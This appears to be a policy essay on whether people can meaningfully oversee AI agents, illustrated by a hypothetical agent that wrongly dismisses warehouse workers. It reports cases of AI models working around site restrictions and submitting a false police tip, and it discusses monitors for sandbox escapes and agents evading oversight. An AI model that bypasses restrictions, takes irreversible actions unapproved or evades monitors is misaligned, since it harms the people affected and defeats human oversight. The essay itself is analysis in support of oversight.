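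In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She neglected a real duty, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that nearly always works and take over within seconds when it doesn't, which people do poorly.

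The law reduces this problem for dismissals, because fines under the AI Act and penalties under California's SB 947 fall on companies rather than on the manager who approved the dismissal. Individuals can still be blamed within the company and in public. For example, California requires health insurers to name the professional responsible for a denial, which could direct a patient's anger at a doctor who had a few minutes for each file.

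Corrêa and colleagues describe the appointed overseers as the last and weakest link, and argue that the employer should identify and test their tasks before assigning them. The EDPS recommends that an organisation investigate why its arrangements let a mistake through before it asks why one person missed it. For example, if a manager had an hour to clear 200 names, disciplining that manager over the one dismissal that reached a tribunal would not reduce the number of names to clear next month.

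## Can people oversee AI agents in the way these laws assume?

Most experiments on human oversight asked people to judge one recommendation at a time, and legislators had much the same situation in mind when they wrote the oversight rules. The rules assume that a system produces a distinct output, that a person has the time and ability to judge it, and that someone can stop the system without causing harm. All four assumptions are doubtful for Version C, the agent built on a language model.

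Suppose a manager tells Version C to "deal with this month's underperformers". The agent takes 40 steps and then reports that it has dismissed six pickers.

| Steps | What Version C does | Is this "the decision"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Chooses a four-week period and a target of 90 items an hour | It sets the standard but names nobody |
| 4–19 | Reads speeds, warnings and absences | Probably not |
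| 20–24 | Ranks the pickers and selects six | Most likely |
| 25–36 | Drafts the letters | No |
| 37–40 | Sends the letters, stops pay and cancels badges | It puts the decision into effect |

One of the six is the picker with the broken scanner. Version C read her recorded speed of 84 items an hour but never opened the maintenance records, which contain the scanner's fault reports. A manager could read all 40 steps and find nothing wrong with any of them, because the agent's mistake was leaving out a step.

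### How the assumptions hold up

California's SB 947 requires a human to corroborate an "output", and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to override one. Version C produces many outputs, and each depends on earlier ones. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and the errors are independent, about 18% of 40-step runs contain at least one error. Many of these errors would be harmless, but the manager can't tell from the finished letter which ones matter.

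*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that people can't easily oversee agents that work at superhuman speed, especially when several agents interact. For dismissals, employers can largely choose the speed, because the software can pause until a manager responds and no dismissal has to be finished in two minutes. Gardhouse and colleagues add that waiting is expensive because companies buy agents to work unattended, but that is a weak objection when someone's job is at stake.

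The manager's ability to judge is a bigger problem. She can check whether a speed is correct, but she can't tell why the agent relied on it. The company that built the agent may not know either. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, that company needs detailed information about the underlying model to help users interpret results, and the AI Act doesn't require the model's developer to disclose enough. Asking Version C for its reasons helps only partly, since a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the result.

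Stopping an agent halfway can also cause problems. At step 38 the letters may have gone out while the payroll still lists all six workers as employed, and a UK employer generally needs a worker's agreement to withdraw a notice of dismissal. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an emergency stop works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it, and that a rollback needs a safe state to return to. They call Article 14's assumptions naive. That criticism seems too broad for a dismissal tool, because the company can create a safe state by holding every letter in a queue for a day. It is more convincing for an agent that can use any website or program it finds.

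### Which step is the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a score can count as a decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this brings many AI scoring services within the article, even where a person nominally decides later.

The same reasoning suggests that a manager who approves only the finished letters reviews the agent's work too late. If she draws strongly on the agent's choice of six names, that choice was probably the decision, and no person took part in it.

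Not every step can count as a decision, because the company would then have to explain dozens of them to each worker. A workable test would be whether a step is the first to single out a worker for dismissal. Under Colorado's law, it hardly matters which step is the decision, because an output only has to materially influence the result.

Version C could also show the manager a plan before it starts. The plan might be to find pickers below 90 items an hour, check their warnings and leave records, and send dismissal notices. Approving this plan doesn't amount to reviewing anyone's dismissal, since the plan names no workers. Approval is closer to designing the system, which the ICO doesn't count as human involvement. But if the plan lists six workers with the evidence for each, and the manager examines the evidence and can remove a name, her approval could well be meaningful.

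Even then, her approval should cover only what the plan describes. If Version C can't access the leave database, it might estimate absences from gaps in the scanner data. The manager approved only a check of the records, so the agent should stop and ask her again before estimating.

### Who is the deployer when agents call other agents?

Version C might send the attendance records to another company's agent, which wrongly counts sick leave as unexplained absence. The warehouse company clearly deploys Version C, but it is unclear whether it also deploys the other agent, which nobody there chose or has heard of. If Version C's vendor built the other agent into its product, the vendor is probably responsible for the design of the whole system. If Version C found the other agent on its own, that agent's developer may never have intended it for managing workers.

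Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and doubt that duties to share information can solve it. The problem also affects incident reports, which the AI Act requires only when someone can establish a causal link between the system and the harm. The Act's main oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which can be hard to identify. In one study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

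Regulators have focused first on the organisation that uses the agent. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a Dutch regulator has warned that this organisation remains accountable, and Spain's data protection authority issued guidance on agents and the GDPR in February 2026. This is the right place to start for dismissals, because the warehouse company gave Version C access to the personnel database and can take it away. But being accountable doesn't give the company the other agent's logs. It would need a contract to get them, or it could block Version C from using agents whose operators won't supply them.

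Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that deployers don't have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That reading is probably too pessimistic, because the provider must describe the measures in its instructions and the deployer must follow those instructions. A regulator could build a case on those two duties, though an explicit duty to carry out the measures would be clearer.

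### How long a mistake can go unnoticed

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state or local agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

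Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July one model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to Philadelphia police, who did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody forwarded it to the police. The police still criticised the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

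The 81 days cover both finding the tip and reporting it, so Anthropic may have found it sooner. But if an employer took as long to tell a worker that an agent had dismissed her by mistake, she could go nearly three months without wages.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's review of some earlier security incidents, shows how difficult it is to search an agent's logs. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The agent missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident, and Anthropic discovered the omission while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. Reviewing those for one minute each would take one person about 85 years of full-time work. The wider search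 found no other incidents as serious.

These were one company's tests and internal uses, so they don't establish how often agents misbehave at an ordinary employer. The warehouse company would also have far fewer logs to read. But Anthropic knows more about reading such logs than almost any employer, and its first search still missed some. The outside evaluator's request exposed the gap, which is a reason to give regulators access to logs too.

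### Approval before irreversible actions

A law could let Version C read files and draft letters freely but require a manager's approval before it sends a notice, stops someone's pay or cancels a badge. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for requiring approval only for selected actions, because sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 "while defeating its purpose".

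If Version C took 40 steps for each of 200 workers, a manager who spent 18 seconds on each step would need 40 hours and still wouldn't have examined any worker's case properly. Proper review would take 67 hours, but it might reveal the scanner fault.

The main difficulty is that an agent's harmless-looking steps can settle the outcome before the approval rule applies. The manager then sees a finished letter with a plausible reason, which people tend to approve. Her screen should therefore show evidence the agent didn't select, such as fault reports and the worker's own account.

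Someone also has to list the irreversible actions in advance. This is manageable for a dismissal tool, which can take only a few such actions, but nobody could write a complete list for a general office agent. With the dismissal tool, the company can also withhold the passwords those actions require, so that Version C can't send a notice even if it tries to work around the restriction.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* interprets Article 14 as requiring a choice among levels of oversight in each instance, and concludes that no existing enforcement software provides this. Article 14 does require oversight to suit the risk and the system's autonomy, but a regulator might accept a fixed list of actions that always need approval, which would be much easier to check.

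### Samples and logs

Reading a sample of an agent's logs takes less time, but it happens after the harm and misses many mistakes. If 10 of 200 dismissals are mistaken and a supervisor checks 10 files at random, the chance of finding at least one mistaken dismissal in the sample is about 41%. Because the ICO doesn't accept spot checks as human involvement, a UK employer that relied on them would still owe safeguards to the workers whose files weren't checked.

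A defender of sampling would say that it is meant to find faults in the system, not to protect each worker. One case with a broken scanner should lead the company to recheck everyone who used that scanner. The supervisor can also choose files by risk, starting with workers whose speed dropped suddenly. Sampling is a good way to oversee shift rotas, which a manager can correct the next day, but for dismissals it is useful only in addition to a check beforehand.

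### AI systems that monitor agents

Only software can read every step as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor for Version C could similarly hold any notice to a worker whose scanner has an open fault report.

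Article 14 of the AI Act requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system and mentions interface tools, so an AI monitor can help the human overseer but can't be the overseer. The monitor's approval also doesn't count as human involvement under the GDPR or UK law, or as human corroboration under SB 947. If one AI system selects a worker for dismissal and another agrees, the decision is still solely automated.

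A monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent, particularly if both use the same model. It can also exhaust the person it alerts. Suppose 10 of Version C's 8,000 steps are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The manager gets 89 alerts, 80 of them false, and will probably start to dismiss them without looking.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe experiments in which a Claude agent ran an office vending machine. The first attempt lost money. A later attempt used better models and tools, added a second agent to supervise as chief executive, and did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the supervisor helped, but a supervisor that works in one workplace may fail in another.

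An agent might also evade its monitor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that the text used to train language models contains many examples of people, organisations and AI systems avoiding oversight, and argues that European standards must address this. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to evade oversight as a source of systemic risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues find little in it about specific controls.

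These problems are reasons to test monitors, which is easier than testing managers because software can process thousands of planted errors in a day. A law could then make a named person accountable for how many errors the monitor misses and for every unopened alert. People can do that task, although it differs from judging a dismissal.

Banning AI from the review wouldn't guarantee unaided human judgement either. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) recounts a news report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. Managers with 200 files might do the same, using an untested tool.

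### Uses without an adequate overseer

Some critics would keep agents out of certain work altogether. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues argued in *Fully autonomous AI agents should not be developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up control. According to Crick, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended prohibiting very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. Companies sometimes impose narrower limits on themselves. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings.

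Banning the agent also means losing whatever it does better than people. If managers working alone make more mistakes than Version C, some workers will lose their jobs because it was banned. A regulator would also have to decide when no adequate overseer exists, and it has no agreed test for that.

The EU's Platform Work Directive allows only people to terminate a courier's account. Reserving a particular action for people in this way avoids much of this difficulty, because the rule applies whether or not the software counts as an agent. Under a similar rule for warehouses, Version C could still gather evidence and point out reasons to keep a worker. Legislators could allow exceptions for employers that prove their arrangements catch errors, which would put the burden of proof where Green wants it.

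### When the system judges better than its reviewer

An agent may eventually judge whether to dismiss an employee better than the managers who review its decisions, and people who review a very accurate system can introduce more errors than they correct. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq questioned whether people should have such a right and suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better. Taken to its conclusion, this argument means that a requirement for human oversight should lapse once a machine is reliably more accurate than people and at least as fair.

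The case for letting the oversight requirement lapse is strongest where mistakes in either direction hurt the person concerned. A doctor who overrules an AI's correct diagnosis may leave a sick patient untreated or treat a healthy one. The case is weaker for dismissals if the law gives the manager only a veto. Because she can cancel dismissals but not add any, she can't increase the number of wrongful ones, however poor her judgement. Her mistakes keep some unsuitable workers in their jobs, at the employer's expense. She could still use the veto unfairly, for example by sparing workers who resemble her, so the employer should keep a record of whom she spares.

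Somebody also has to show that the machine is better, which is hard for dismissals because it rarely becomes clear later whether a dismissal was right. A tool that agrees with past managers 99% of the time may only reproduce their prejudices.

Requiring a human can serve purposes other than correcting errors. Crick cites research by Crootof and colleagues, who found that people in automated systems may also be there to justify decisions, accept responsibility or add friction. Friction can protect workers, since a company can't dismiss 200 people in a morning if its managers need 20 minutes for each dismissal. Crick worries that institutions will treat human hesitation as a defect and design systems to eliminate it.

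Supporters of Huq's position could answer that the law can achieve most of this without a reviewer, by making the company liable, imposing a waiting period and giving the worker a meeting with someone who listens. This is a good answer, and it suggests replacing routine sign-offs with hearings once review stops reducing errors. But the company would still need people who can take over from the system. If no manager has decided a dismissal for ten years, the company may have nobody who can notice that the system has got worse.

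A legislature that keeps the requirement for these reasons still has to define what the person must do. Governments can easily promise human oversight without defining it. After the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither account specifies how much an officer must know about a recommendation, or how long the officer must have to reject it.
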